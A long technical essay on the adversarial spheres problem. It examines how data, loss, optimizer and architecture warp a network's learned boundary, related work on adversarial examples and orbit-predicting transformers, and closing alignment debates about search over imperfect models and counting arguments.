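for every axis. When B is very large, this is nearly the original interval from 1/R² to 1. As B shrinks, the interval narrows, and it closes completely at B = (R² + 1)/(R² − 1), which is about 3.9. At that point all 500 coefficients must equal 2/(R² + 1), or about 0.743. The maximum-margin solution is therefore a sphere of radius 1.16, which makes no errors. The penalty does not include W₁, so the margin problem does not create the preference for low rank that would pull training away from this solution.

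The answer is the same for a fixed set of a million examples. Making B smaller than 3.9 would require a symmetric matrix M for which xᵀMx, calculated from the direction of x alone, is larger for every outer training point than for every inner one. A point's direction is unrelated to its label, so by Cover's theorem, a classical result on separating points with random labels, such a matrix almost certainly doesn't exist once the number of points is well above twice the number of adjustable coefficients. A symmetric 500×500 matrix has 125,250 coefficients, which puts the threshold at about 250,000 points. With a million, the maximum-margin solution is almost certainly the same sphere. Training also can't get stuck at a poor KKT point as long as W₁ maps no direction to zero, because the KKT conditions are linear in b and the entries of w·W₁ᵀW₁.

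With less data, the boundary with the widest margin may be a warped ellipsoid. Bekasov and Murray's simpler model had 500 adjustable weights, which puts the threshold at about 1,000 points, the size of their small training set. That fits their finding that the attack succeeded when the model was trained on the small set and failed when it was trained on a large one.

Margin theory thus predicts that the million-example run would eventually reach a perfect solution, but it ended at a badly warped ellipsoid. The theorem assumes gradient flow, whereas Gilmer and colleagues used Adam. They also stopped after a million steps, and Kunin and colleagues warn that the effects of margin maximization may appear only at impractically low losses. To observe these effects, Vardi and colleagues steadily raised the learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The run from a perfect start also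 suggests that training was far from its limit, because it very probably began close to the maximum-margin solution and still developed errors.

The linear theory suggests how training could move away from a sphere that it would eventually approach. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights are the sum of a maximum-margin part that grows like log t and a remainder that, for almost all datasets, stays bounded. If the quadratic network behaves similarly, the growing part is the sphere, and the remainder is a warp that fits accidental features of the training set. The warp's effect would shrink as the scores grew, but so slowly that most of it might remain after a million steps.

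## What warps the learned boundary: data, loss, optimizer or architecture

Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network once on fresh data and once on a fixed set of a million examples, and only the run on the fixed set ended with a warped boundary. Both runs used the same architecture, loss and optimizer, so the data supply evidently made a difference. But the comparison doesn't show that data would matter as much with another loss, optimizer or architecture.

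### A million labels are a million inequalities

We can write the quadratic network's logit as xᵀAx + b, where A = w·W₁ᵀW₁ is a symmetric 500×500 matrix. A has 125,250 free entries, so with b there are 125,251 numbers to determine. Five points from the parabola determined five coefficients because each point gave the exact value of the function, and so an equation. A class label gives only the sign of the logit, which is an inequality, so even a million examples may not determine all these numbers.

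A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the training set contains the inner points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the outer point (1.3, 0). The ellipse 0.9x₁² + 0.1x₂² = 1 puts all four on the correct side, but it misclassifies the outer point (0, 1.3), where the left side of the equation is only 0.17. The four labels rule out many ellipses, but a whole range of others still fits them, including some that are badly wrong.

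More examples shrink this region very slowly in high dimensions. Even fifty million would almost certainly not rule out the ellipsoid that is wrong along every axis. The fresh data must therefore have helped through the loss, which depends on the size of each logit as well as its sign.

If the boundary is a sphere, all inner points have the same logit, and so do all outer points. Every point in a class then contributes a gradient of the same size to A. With unlimited data, the combined gradient is equally strong in every direction, but in a fixed sample it varies slightly. Among 500,000 random inner points, the average squared extent along the most over-represented direction is about 6% above its expected value. A network can lower its training loss by fitting its boundary to these chance variations.

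The theory of linear classifiers suggested that the learned function would be a growing spherical term plus a bounded warp that fits accidental features of the sample. Fitting the sample's imbalances lowers the loss, but the warp also makes the logits vary from point to point, which raises it. In a rough calculation for the exponential loss, these effects balance when the warp changes the logit by up to 8 or 9 where an axis meets the inner sphere. This size doesn't depend on how confident the network is, so the warp matters less as the typical logits grow.

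At typical logits of ±3, which correspond to an average loss of about 0.05, roughly 65% of the axis coefficients would be wrong. At ±15, all of them would be correct and the average loss would be below a millionth. A network that had fully adapted to the fixed million should therefore be perfect at a very low loss.

"Adversarial Spheres" reports in one passage that 65% of the coefficients were wrong and in another that 79% were. It does not give the training loss for that run, but a loss of 0.05 would be surprisingly high after a million steps. Random variation in the sample can thus explain some of the warp produced by a fixed training set, but probably not all of it. Training may have stopped well short of the best boundary for its own data. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since the paper reports only one run of each kind.

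### Training points moved to the other sphere

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a more direct way a network's errors can depend on its training data. They trained a neural network on two concentric spheres, then moved each training point straight outward or inward to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every moved point. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) describes the experiment.

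A set of moved training points has random directions and correct labels, so nobody could distinguish it from fresh test data without seeing the original training set. The network was accurate on real test data, but its errors were concentrated in the directions of its training points, where it had apparently learned to associate each direction with a label.

Nagarajan and Kolter used this result to criticise uniform convergence, a common way to prove that a network will generalize. Such a proof sets an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error, which must hold for all the functions that training might produce, on nearly all possible training sets at once. But the moved points are also a typical training set, and the network gets all of them wrong despite its low true error. The limit must therefore be almost as large as possible, so the proof guarantees almost nothing about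 how well the network generalizes.

Bachmann and colleagues explained the failure by studying infinitely wide ReLU networks trained on squared error. In this limit, gradient descent is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to each training point. They set every bias to zero except the output bias, which is a constant added to the network's final output. They proved that for any point x and any positive number c, the trained network f satisfies

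f(cx) = c·f(x) + (1 − c)·β²γ

where β² is the variance of the output bias at the start of training, and γ is a number that depends on the training set but not on x. Setting c close to zero shows that β²γ is the network's output at the centre of the spheres. The formula therefore describes a straight line: as we move out from the centre in any direction, the output changes at a constant rate.

The main example used spheres with radii of 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions, with a target of +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one. If the output at an inner training point is the correct +1, the line must fall steeply from above 10.1 at the centre to be negative at the outer sphere. If the output at an outer training point is the correct −1, the line must start above 9.1 to be positive at the inner sphere. A line that meets both targets exactly starts at about 19.2.

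Without an output bias, the network's output at the centre is zero. The network then gives the same label to all points in the same direction from the centre, so it must misclassify every training point moved to the other sphere along that direction. This architecture cannot represent the true function. With a small output bias, the network can in principle tell the spheres apart, but when trained on little data it still relies mostly on direction.

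The formula also predicts that accuracy on the moved points changes in jumps. Accuracy is 0% when the output at the centre is below 9.1 and 100% when it is above 10.1. In between, it equals the outer sphere's share of the training data. Bachmann and colleagues observed these jumps at the predicted sample sizes. As the training set grows, the output at the centre approaches 19.2, so enough data removes the effect.

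A larger output bias at the start of training can also remove it without extra data. Bachmann and colleagues confirmed this in a finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained by gradient descent. They also tested Nagarajan and Kolter's idea that one might split the network into a clean part that generalizes and a noisy part that causes the errors. The component most closely aligned with the labels classified all the training and test data correctly but still failed on the moved points when data were scarce.

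The same explanation doesn't work for the quadratic network trained on a million examples. That network could separate at most about 250,000 training examples by direction alone. With a million, it had to use length as well, and it failed by using length unevenly.

### What the average loss leaves out

Gilmer and colleagues attribute the model's drift from a perfect starting point to a training objective that doesn't directly track accuracy. A calculation at the starting point shows how large this mismatch is.

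In the simplest version of that start, w = 20, b = −26.45 and every axis coefficient is 0.756. If the coefficients were instead normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 30 of the 500 would be wrong, and two or three would be below 0.5. An outer point at the end of an axis with a coefficient of 0.5 would have a logit of −4.1, so the network would give it a 98% probability of being inner.

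This damage would raise the expected loss by only about 2%, because a typical point combines all 500 coefficients and its logit would change by 0.17 on the inner sphere and 0.28 on the outer one. Increasing both w and b by 1% would lower the loss by about 6%, since it would make every typical prediction slightly more confident. The average loss can therefore fall while the boundary gets worse.

On fresh data, the loss is lower for the sphere than for a warped boundary. But a moderate warp raises the loss so little that other effects, such as batch noise or chance patterns in a fixed sample, can easily outweigh the difference.

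The ReLU network gives similar evidence late in training. Its loss on fresh samples fell below 10⁻⁹, but the average distance from an inner point to the nearest error the attack could find levelled off at about 0.18, or about 0.7 in 100 dimensions. The measured loss can miss such errors because it is an average over sampled points, and it includes an error only if one of those points lands on it.

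### Why squared error would determine the sphere

With squared error, each label becomes an equation. The argument below is a derivation, and Gilmer and colleagues did not report such an experiment. Let the network's target be 0 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one, and train it to minimise the squared difference between the target and xᵀAx + b. The function

f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/(R² − 1)

equals 0 when ‖x‖ = 1 and 1 when ‖x‖ = R, so it fits every possible example exactly. The quadratic network can compute it.

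An exact fit to a training example x with target t requires xᵀAx + b = t. This equation is linear in the entries of A and in b, which together give 125,251 unknowns. If the training set contains 125,251 points in general position, with at least one on each sphere, the equations have exactly one solution, which must be f because f satisfies them all.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows this. The function a·x₁² + c·x₁x₂ + d·x₂² + b has four unknowns. The inner points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a + b = 0 and d + b = 0. The point (0.6, 0.8) then gives c = 0, and the outer point (1.3, 0) gives 1.69a + b = 1. The only solution is (x₁² + x₂² − 1)/0.69. The four points now determine a circle, although their labels alone also allowed a badly wrong ellipse.

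The network would then classify a point as outer if its output were above ½, which puts the boundary at the maximum-margin sphere, with a radius of 1.16. With a million examples, there are about eight equations for each unknown, so any warped ellipsoid would have a positive training loss.

Squared error should also correct a warp more effectively than cross-entropy. If the axis coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.3, the network could still classify almost every point correctly, but it would typically miss its target by about 0.04 on the inner sphere and 0.06 on the outer one. Those misses still produce a gradient under squared error, which moves the coefficients closer together. With cross-entropy, the gradient from each correctly classified point shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident, even if the coefficients are still wrong.

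Squared error is not enough with every architecture. Bachmann and colleagues used it, and their networks still misclassified the moved training points. A wide ReLU network can fit a small training set exactly in many ways, so fitting the training points doesn't determine the function between them. The quadratic network has half a million weights, but its parameters affect the output through only 125,251 adjustable combinations. The derivation depends on this and on having more than 125,251 examples.

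### Adam and the coordinate axes

Gilmer and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, whose behaviour depends on the choice of coordinate axes because each parameter has its own step size. If we rotate the data and the starting weights together, gradient descent learns the same boundary, rotated, but Adam may learn a different one.

Two papers from 2025 show how much the choice of optimizer can matter. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on clusters of points in the plane in *The Rich and the Simple*. In one example, positively labelled points cluster around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and negatively labelled points cluster around (−0.375, 0). The best boundary between them is bent. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, which could learn a bent boundary through the origin.

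With gradient descent, all the hidden units turned towards the horizontal axis, and the network learned a straight vertical boundary that depended only on the first coordinate. With Adam, the units with positive output weights split into two groups, pointing towards (1, 1) and (1, −1). The resulting boundary was bent and closer to the best one.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for gradient flow and sign gradient descent, assuming unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. When a unit's gradient is large in the first coordinate and small in the second, gradient descent keeps those proportions in its update, while sign gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount. The second coordinate therefore influences the unit's direction much more under sign gradient descent. For units with negative output weights, the steps in the second coordinate alternate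 in sign and cancel out, so those units end up along the horizontal axis.

They also found that Adam did better than SGD on several datasets with a simple but misleading feature, such as images of digits with a coloured patch that stops predicting the label at test time. They do not conclude that Adam is always preferable, and note that a preference for simple functions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

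In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) tested whether Adam keeps its advantage over gradient descent when the data are rotated. In one illustration, after they rotated the clusters by less than six degrees, Adam and sign gradient descent learned straight boundaries that were farther from the best boundary than gradient descent's. They also proved that for any nontrivial rotation, some arrangement of clusters makes sign gradient descent switch from a bent boundary to the straight line x₁ = −x₂.

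As a remedy, they changed the axes of the parameter space before training. They collected gradients at random parameter settings, found the main directions in which those gradients vary, and used these directions as the new axes. Adam then learned a bent boundary whatever the rotation. DePavia and colleagues show that related optimizers, including Shampoo, also benefit from this change.

These experiments undermine any general claim that Adam favours richer or truer functions. They don't directly explain the warped ellipsoid, though, because a sphere looks the same after any rotation, so only the random sample and the network's weights can make one direction differ from another.

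The margin that Adam maximises doesn't explain the warp either. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a result that, on separable data, a linear classifier trained with Adam maximises the margin relative to its largest weight, while one trained with gradient descent maximises it relative to the length of the whole weight vector. Bekasov and Murray's model is linear in the squared coordinates, so we can compare the two margins there. If the training set covers both spheres completely and the output bias counts as a weight, maximising either margin gives the same spherical boundary, with radius 1.16.

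Adam's step size is a more plausible cause. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a parameter whose gradient is mostly noise still moves by about the learning rate at each step, in a direction that keeps changing. Plain SGD's steps shrink with the gradients as the loss falls, but Adam's do not until the gradients are small compared with the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

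We can estimate the effect on the network that started at a perfect solution. We again assume that w = 20 and that each of 500 hidden units copies one coordinate. The weights that mix different coordinates start at zero, and their average gradient is zero. But every batch of 50 points contains accidental correlations, which move these weights at random. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each would typically move about 0.003 in 1,000 steps.

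That is a tiny change in any one weight, but there are about 250,000 of them, and together they can stretch the ellipsoid. By a standard result on random matrices, the axis coefficients would spread as much as 0.21 on either side of 0.756. The lower limit is only 0.164 below 0.756, so some coefficients would already be wrong. This agrees with the finding that the attack could find errors after 1,000 steps. The stretching requires no repeated examples, so it could also happen on fresh data.

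The estimate depends on the exact starting weights, which Gilmer and colleagues do not specify. The same starting boundary with w = 1 and correspondingly larger hidden weights would spread by only about 0.05, too little to cause errors. The estimate also suggests how the online run could end at a perfect solution despite the noise. As training continues, the weights grow, so steps of the same size change the boundary less and less.

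Networks trained without Adam also make errors on the spheres. Bekasov and Murray used L-BFGS, and the attack still found confident mistakes when they trained on 1,000 points. Bachmann and colleagues found that a network trained by gradient descent failed on its training points after they were moved. Adam may have helped warp the quadratic network's boundary, but we can't tell how much from the reported runs, because they all used Adam on that network.

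### The functions an architecture makes available

Fan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned*, showed how easy the spheres can be for the right architecture. Their quadratic neuron computes

(w₁ᵀx + b₁)(w₂ᵀx + b₂) + w₃ᵀ(x⊙x) + b₃

and then applies a ReLU. Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are lists of weights, and x⊙x is the list of squared coordinates. If w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ are all zero and every entry of w₃ is 1, the expression is the squared length of x plus a constant. A single neuron can therefore compute the true function.

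They generated 2,000 slightly noisy points around each of two spheres, with radii of 0.7 and 1, and used 80% of the points for training. One quadratic neuron classified every test point correctly in each setting they tried, from 3 dimensions to 200. ReLU networks with one hidden layer did much worse as the dimension grew:

| Dimensions | Quadratic neurons | Accuracy | ReLU neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
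| 3 | 1 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 40 | 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 150 | 99.75% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 350 | 88.25% |
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 700 | 82.75% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the ReLU results to limited capacity, because enclosing a high-dimensional ball with flat pieces can take an exponential number of neurons. But their network with 700 ReLUs and 200 inputs had about 140,000 weights and only 3,200 training examples, so overfitting could explain much of its poor accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network was not much wider, yet it classified every random test point correctly in 500 dimensions. It also had a second hidden layer and fifty million training examples, so comparing the two experiments doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of data.

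The quadratic neuron's perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Each test set had only 800 points, which a warped ellipsoid could easily classify correctly, and Fan and colleagues did not search the spheres for errors. The neuron does have far fewer ways to be wrong than the network with 1,000 hidden units, since it has only about 600 parameters in 200 dimensions. A model given only the length of each input would have just a threshold to learn and could not produce a warped boundary, but we would have supplied most of the answer by choosing that input.

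An approach that supplies less of the answer is to compare points with one another. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that such a method can produce a nearly perfect classifier on the spheres. It starts with a graph, in which each training point is a node, and adds the new point as another node. Two nodes are connected if the distance between their points is at most T, which for these spheres is

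T = √2 + (R − 1)/4

With R = 1.3, this distance is about 1.49. It is slightly more than the usual distance between two inner points, so most inner training points are connected in one large cluster. It is less than the usual distance from an outer point to any other point, so an outer point usually has no connections.

The method then calculates features from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected. The relevant eigenvectors assign the same value to all nodes in a connected group, so a new point that joins the inner group gets the same features as the inner training points, and an isolated point gets different ones. A simple classifier can use these features to tell the spheres apart. Moving a typical point by up to (R − 1)/8 does not change its group.

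Copying the label of the nearest training example fails on the spheres, but Garg and colleagues' method succeeds by comparing distances with a fixed threshold. In high dimensions, two random points are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is nearly the sum of their squared lengths. The method can therefore estimate a new point's length from its distance to an inner training point.

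The fraction of errors the theorem allows shrinks exponentially with the dimension but grows with the number of training points. These errors include inner training points moved straight out to the outer sphere. Such a point is only 0.3 from where it started, so it connects to the inner cluster and the method treats it as inner. The classifier would therefore get the points that Nagarajan and Kolter moved outward wrong, as their network did. It would usually get the points they moved inward right, because those join the inner cluster, where they now belong.

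In 500 dimensions, a random outer point has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of being within 1.49 of any given inner training point. The method would therefore misclassify about 0.2% of the outer sphere with 100 inner training points and about 2% with 1,000. With 500,000, almost every outer point would connect to the inner cluster. The method works well with a modest amount of data in a high enough dimension, but if the threshold is fixed, adding data eventually makes it worse.

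## Whether the spheres tell us about other tasks

Garg and colleagues could design a method for the spheres because they knew the answer in advance. For most tasks nobody knows it, so it is harder to tell whether errors like those of the warped ellipsoid also occur in them. Davis and a reader argued about this in the comments under his post.

### Smooth and rough boundaries

The reader doubted that the categories people care about have boundaries as smooth as a sphere. Profitable business plans, for example, probably don't fill an ellipsoid around one ideal plan. Davis replied that the spheres don't need to be realistic to be informative. He argued that if training produces a warped boundary when the true boundary is a sphere, it will probably also produce one when the true boundary is complicated, and the warps won't match the real complications.

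The reader then objected that many categories have no smooth boundary, so no classifier for them could be robust. If so, it matters little whether training also misses the few smooth boundaries that exist. The reader compared this to Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. For x³ − x = 0, each step replaces the guess x with 2x³/(3x² − 1), and the solutions are −1, 0 and 1. Starting guesses of 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47 lead to 0, −1, 1 and −1 respectively.

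Davis answered that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to exist and be learnable, and that some function connects business plans to profits. He worried that a model could be accurate on every normal plan while someone could easily construct an artificial plan that it gets wrong. He blamed the learning methods for this, not the subject matter.

Newton's method partly supports both of them. The rule takes one line to write, so a simple true function can have a rough boundary. Near 0.45, no classifier can be both correct and insensitive to small changes. But a rough boundary justifies fragility only close to that boundary. Every guess above 0.58 leads to 1, so a model that gave another answer for a guess of 5 would be wrong.

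Davis reasons from simple boundaries to complicated ones, which assumes that a sphere is easy to learn. A sphere is easy to describe, but a typical data point gives very little information about any one of the 500 axis coefficients. In some tasks that sound harder, the information is spread less evenly. Training also did find a perfect boundary for the spheres when it used fresh data. Finding out how often training produces badly wrong boundaries on other tasks would take experiments on those tasks.

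As a test, the reader suggested blending the prompts "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain" in different proportions, giving each blend to an image generator, classifying the images and mapping the labels. However, a rough map might only show that the generator or the classifier has rough boundaries, which is the point in dispute.

### Errors close to images

Images are a better test than business plans because people agree on what most photographs show, and a change too small to see shouldn't alter the answer. On the spheres, the error rate alone limits how far errors can be from typical points. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a similar limit holds for MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

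They looked for a hypothetical set of errors that was rare but far from most images. To build it, they found the direction in which the training images vary most, and cut off the most extreme 1% of images with a flat boundary. They also tried a direction in which the images hardly vary, and compared both sets with trained networks:

| Set of errors | Error rate | Average distance to an error |
|---|---:|---:|
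| Constructed, direction of most variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Constructed, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The ordinary network made fewer errors than the first constructed set, but its errors were five times closer to the images, so its error rate does not explain its fragility. On a sphere, the data vary equally in every direction, so flat boundaries with the same error rate are equally far away. In MNIST, most of the variation lies in about 100 directions, and a boundary that cuts across one of the other directions can be close to nearly every image yet put almost none of them on the wrong side.

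Adversarial training changes the objective. At each step, it searches for the perturbation, up to a fixed size, that raises the loss most, and then trains on the perturbed input. Madry and colleagues' network in the table made twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but those errors were almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller.

These results are evidence against explaining image errors by geometry and error rate alone. But they don't show on-distribution errors. Distances on MNIST are measured over the whole space of pixel values, so the nearest misclassified image may be one that nobody would write.

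### Fragile patterns that really predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether such errors come from real patterns in the data. They altered images slightly until a trained network put them in a different class, then labelled each image with that class. For example, an altered photograph of a bird that the network classified as a bicycle would be labelled "bicycle". They then trained a new network only on these images.

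The labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. Only the small alterations connected the label "bicycle" with real bicycles, so those alterations must have contained patterns that real bicycles share. This would also explain why other networks often misclassify an adversarial example made for one network, and may even give it the same wrong label.

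The spheres also have fragile patterns of this kind, such as the sum of only half the squared coordinates, but an attack that exploits them can stay on the spheres, where all the data lie. A network that relied on fragile patterns in photographs might instead be right about every photograph anyone takes and fail only on altered ones. It would then differ from the true function only outside the data.

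One commenter under Davis's post challenged this explanation by pointing to KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play that is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If adversarial examples arise because the training data leave open what people want, programs trained by self-play should avoid them, since the rules of a game determine who wins. A possible reply is that self-play covers only the positions the program's own moves lead to, so an opponent can steer the game into other positions.

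There is also evidence that training with a different objective can find functions much closer to human judgement. Davis describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them with perturbations of up to size 30 (two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130). The perturbations that changed the classifiers' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the images for less than a second. Random perturbations of the same size had no effect on people.

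### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Planetary motion follows a known law, which makes stricter tests possible. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

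They then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

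The comparison was not quite even, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly, while the orbits may have contained little information about them. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. The model was also given positions only to the nearest 0.014 astronomical units (the Earth is one unit from the Sun), and Jupiter shifts the Sun by only about 0.005. This could explain some of the strange formulas, but it less convincingly explains the poor force predictions in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the model was given some of the correct answers.

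The model also originally learned to predict positions, not forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and his ellipses predict positions very well without using forces. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model had not recovered Newton's way of computing orbits, but it doesn't show that the model had learned a wrong function for the orbits themselves.

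Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the setup had made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of learned numbers, which started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from the trained network's lists, they could account for only about 86% of the variation. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

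They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small prediction errors would not build up. They also changed how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law connects three successive positions:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can easily continue the straight line through them, but it has to compute the acceleration to predict how the path bends. With two positions, a linear readout of the network's internal values recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, R² for force was about 0.9, but the readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

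The network that was given 100 positions also made better long-range predictions. Selecting for low prediction error therefore would not have favoured Newton's method over Kepler's, and Liu and colleagues had to restrict the architecture to get a network that used Newton's. They speculate that this network would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Their task was simpler than the original, since every orbit had the same sun. If the sun's mass varied, two positions would no longer determine the next one. A readout also shows only that the information is present in the network, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how a model extrapolates on new tasks.

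Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models on sequences of moves, and the models' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. They then gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the models on a few of these labels, and tested them on other move sequences. A model that keeps track of the board should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same position and tell them apart if they don't. The transformer scored about 0.70 out of 1 for treating the same position alike, whether or not it had first learned to predict moves. Its score for telling different positions apart was 0.84 without learning to predict moves first, and 0.62 with it.

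This seems to happen because the models group together positions with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

### Identical outputs from different internal structures

Even a network that is right on every input may not have recovered the true function's internal structure. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesize that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several redundant pieces, and entangled if those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can match in every observation yet respond differently to interventions.

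In the quadratic network's perfect setting, for example, each of the 500 working hidden units copies one coordinate. A random rotation of the hidden layer leaves every output unchanged but makes all 1,000 units respond to mixtures of coordinates. Deleting a working unit from the original network sets one axis coefficient to zero and does not change the others, whereas deleting any unit from the rotated network roughly halves the coefficient along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

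No test of outputs, even a perfect search for errors, could distinguish these two networks. The difference could matter if someone edited them or trained them on a new task. The claim that gradient descent usually produces the less orderly kind is still a hypothesis.

### When a search relies on the model

Davis's interest in the spheres comes from a concern about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Suppose a model correctly judges whether virtually every ordinary action is good. Using it to guide an enormous search for the action with the best score may still be unsafe, because the search may reach unusual actions that the model misjudges. Davis notes that in 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of his two critical disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

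For the ellipsoid that is wrong along every axis, random testing would take years to find an error, but a gradient search with steps of 0.01 would find one in about 27 steps from a typical inner point.

Davis also presents evidence for optimism. For example, image generators don't leave the nostrils off faces. One commenter replied that nobody would expect strange failures there, because the generator is only producing typical examples of what it has learned. As a harder case, the commenter described a video game in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰ random sequences of button presses scores above 7. A million random sequences would almost certainly include no such score, so a model trained on them would have no data that directly supported its predictions about high-scoring play.

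The argument also needs the premise that, in a search for good actions, the misjudged actions score higher than the truly good ones or are easier to find. The quadratic network shows why this premise is needed. If a search looks through both spheres for the point that the network most confidently labels "inner", it always ends on the inner sphere, however warped the ellipsoid is. This is because the sum that decides the label is lowest along the ellipsoid's longest axis, and on that axis it is 1.69 times higher on the outer sphere than on the inner one. The search goes wrong only if it can't reach the inner sphere. The premise seems likely to hold for hard problems, where good solutions are rare, but it doesn't follow just from the existence of errors.

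Adversarial training is an obvious remedy, but another commenter pointed out that someone has to specify which attacks to expect and label the results correctly. On the spheres, a point's distance from the origin determines its label. For photographs, it is fairly safe to assume that a small change doesn't alter the label. For complicated plans, people would have to judge unusual cases, which is slow, and a search might find plans that fool them too.

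### Whether it matters how many functions fit

In 2025, members of LessWrong debated a related argument for expecting misaligned AI. An essay had compared trained systems to shapes that all pass the same test. It suggested that because many shapes pass, nobody should expect training to produce the one the designers wanted.

A critic objected that this ignores simplicity bias. If training strongly favours simple functions, the number of complicated functions that also fit the data hardly matters. The critic agreed that AI is dangerous, but thought the real difficulty was knowing which training data would lead to the intended behaviour.

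The essay's author accepted that the bias exists but did not think it was strong enough to remove the problem, and wanted those who claim a system is safe to bear the burden of proof. Another participant argued that the simplest function that fits the data need not be safe. The critic replied that this was a different argument, and conceded that a more careful version of the counting argument might work.

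A careful version would weigh each function by how likely training is to produce it. If P(f) is the probability that training ends at function f, then

probability of an unwanted result = (sum of P(f) over unwanted functions that fit) / (sum of P(f) over all functions that fit)

The simple counting argument treats every P(f) as equal. The spheres are evidence against that, because training on fresh data reached a perfect ellipsoid even though accurate but warped ellipsoids vastly outnumber perfect ones.

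Suppose instead that each function has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe it. If the intended function takes 15 bits and there are a million unwanted ones of 40 bits each, the chance of an unwanted result is about 3%. Adding a single unwanted function of 12 bits raises it to about 89%. The critic is right that the number of functions can be misleading, but one unwanted function that is simpler than the intended one is enough to undo the benefit of simplicity bias. The Othello models may have learned such a function, since grouping positions by their legal moves leaves out much of the board but is enough to predict legal moves.

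## Experiments and theory that would characterise the bias

The concentric spheres are a flawed test of whether gradient descent favours the true function. The true boundary is a sphere, the most symmetric boundary possible, so a preference for symmetry would give the same result as a preference for truth.

The data are symmetric too, so plain gradient descent from random weights favours no direction over many runs. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) attributes the symmetry of the learned boundary to that of the data. Averaging the matrices from many runs would therefore give a sphere, even if the boundary from every run were badly warped.

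Random starting weights can also produce a round boundary. An untrained quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has a badly warped boundary, but adding units makes it rounder. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a network with 40,000 random hidden units and a suitable threshold would have all 500 axis coefficients between about 0.63 and 0.98. It would classify every point on the spheres correctly, even though training had set only the threshold.

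### An ellipsoidal target

An ellipsoid with unequal axes would distinguish a bias towards the true function from a bias towards symmetric functions. No one seems to have published this test, so what follows is a proposal.

Choose 500 perpendicular axes at random. Give half of them the number β = 0.5 and the other half β = 1.5. For a point with coordinates z_i along these axes, let

q = Σβ_i z_i²

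Inner points have q = 1 and outer points have q = 1.69. Each point has a random direction and the length that gives the right q. The true function is a threshold on q, which the quadratic network can compute exactly.

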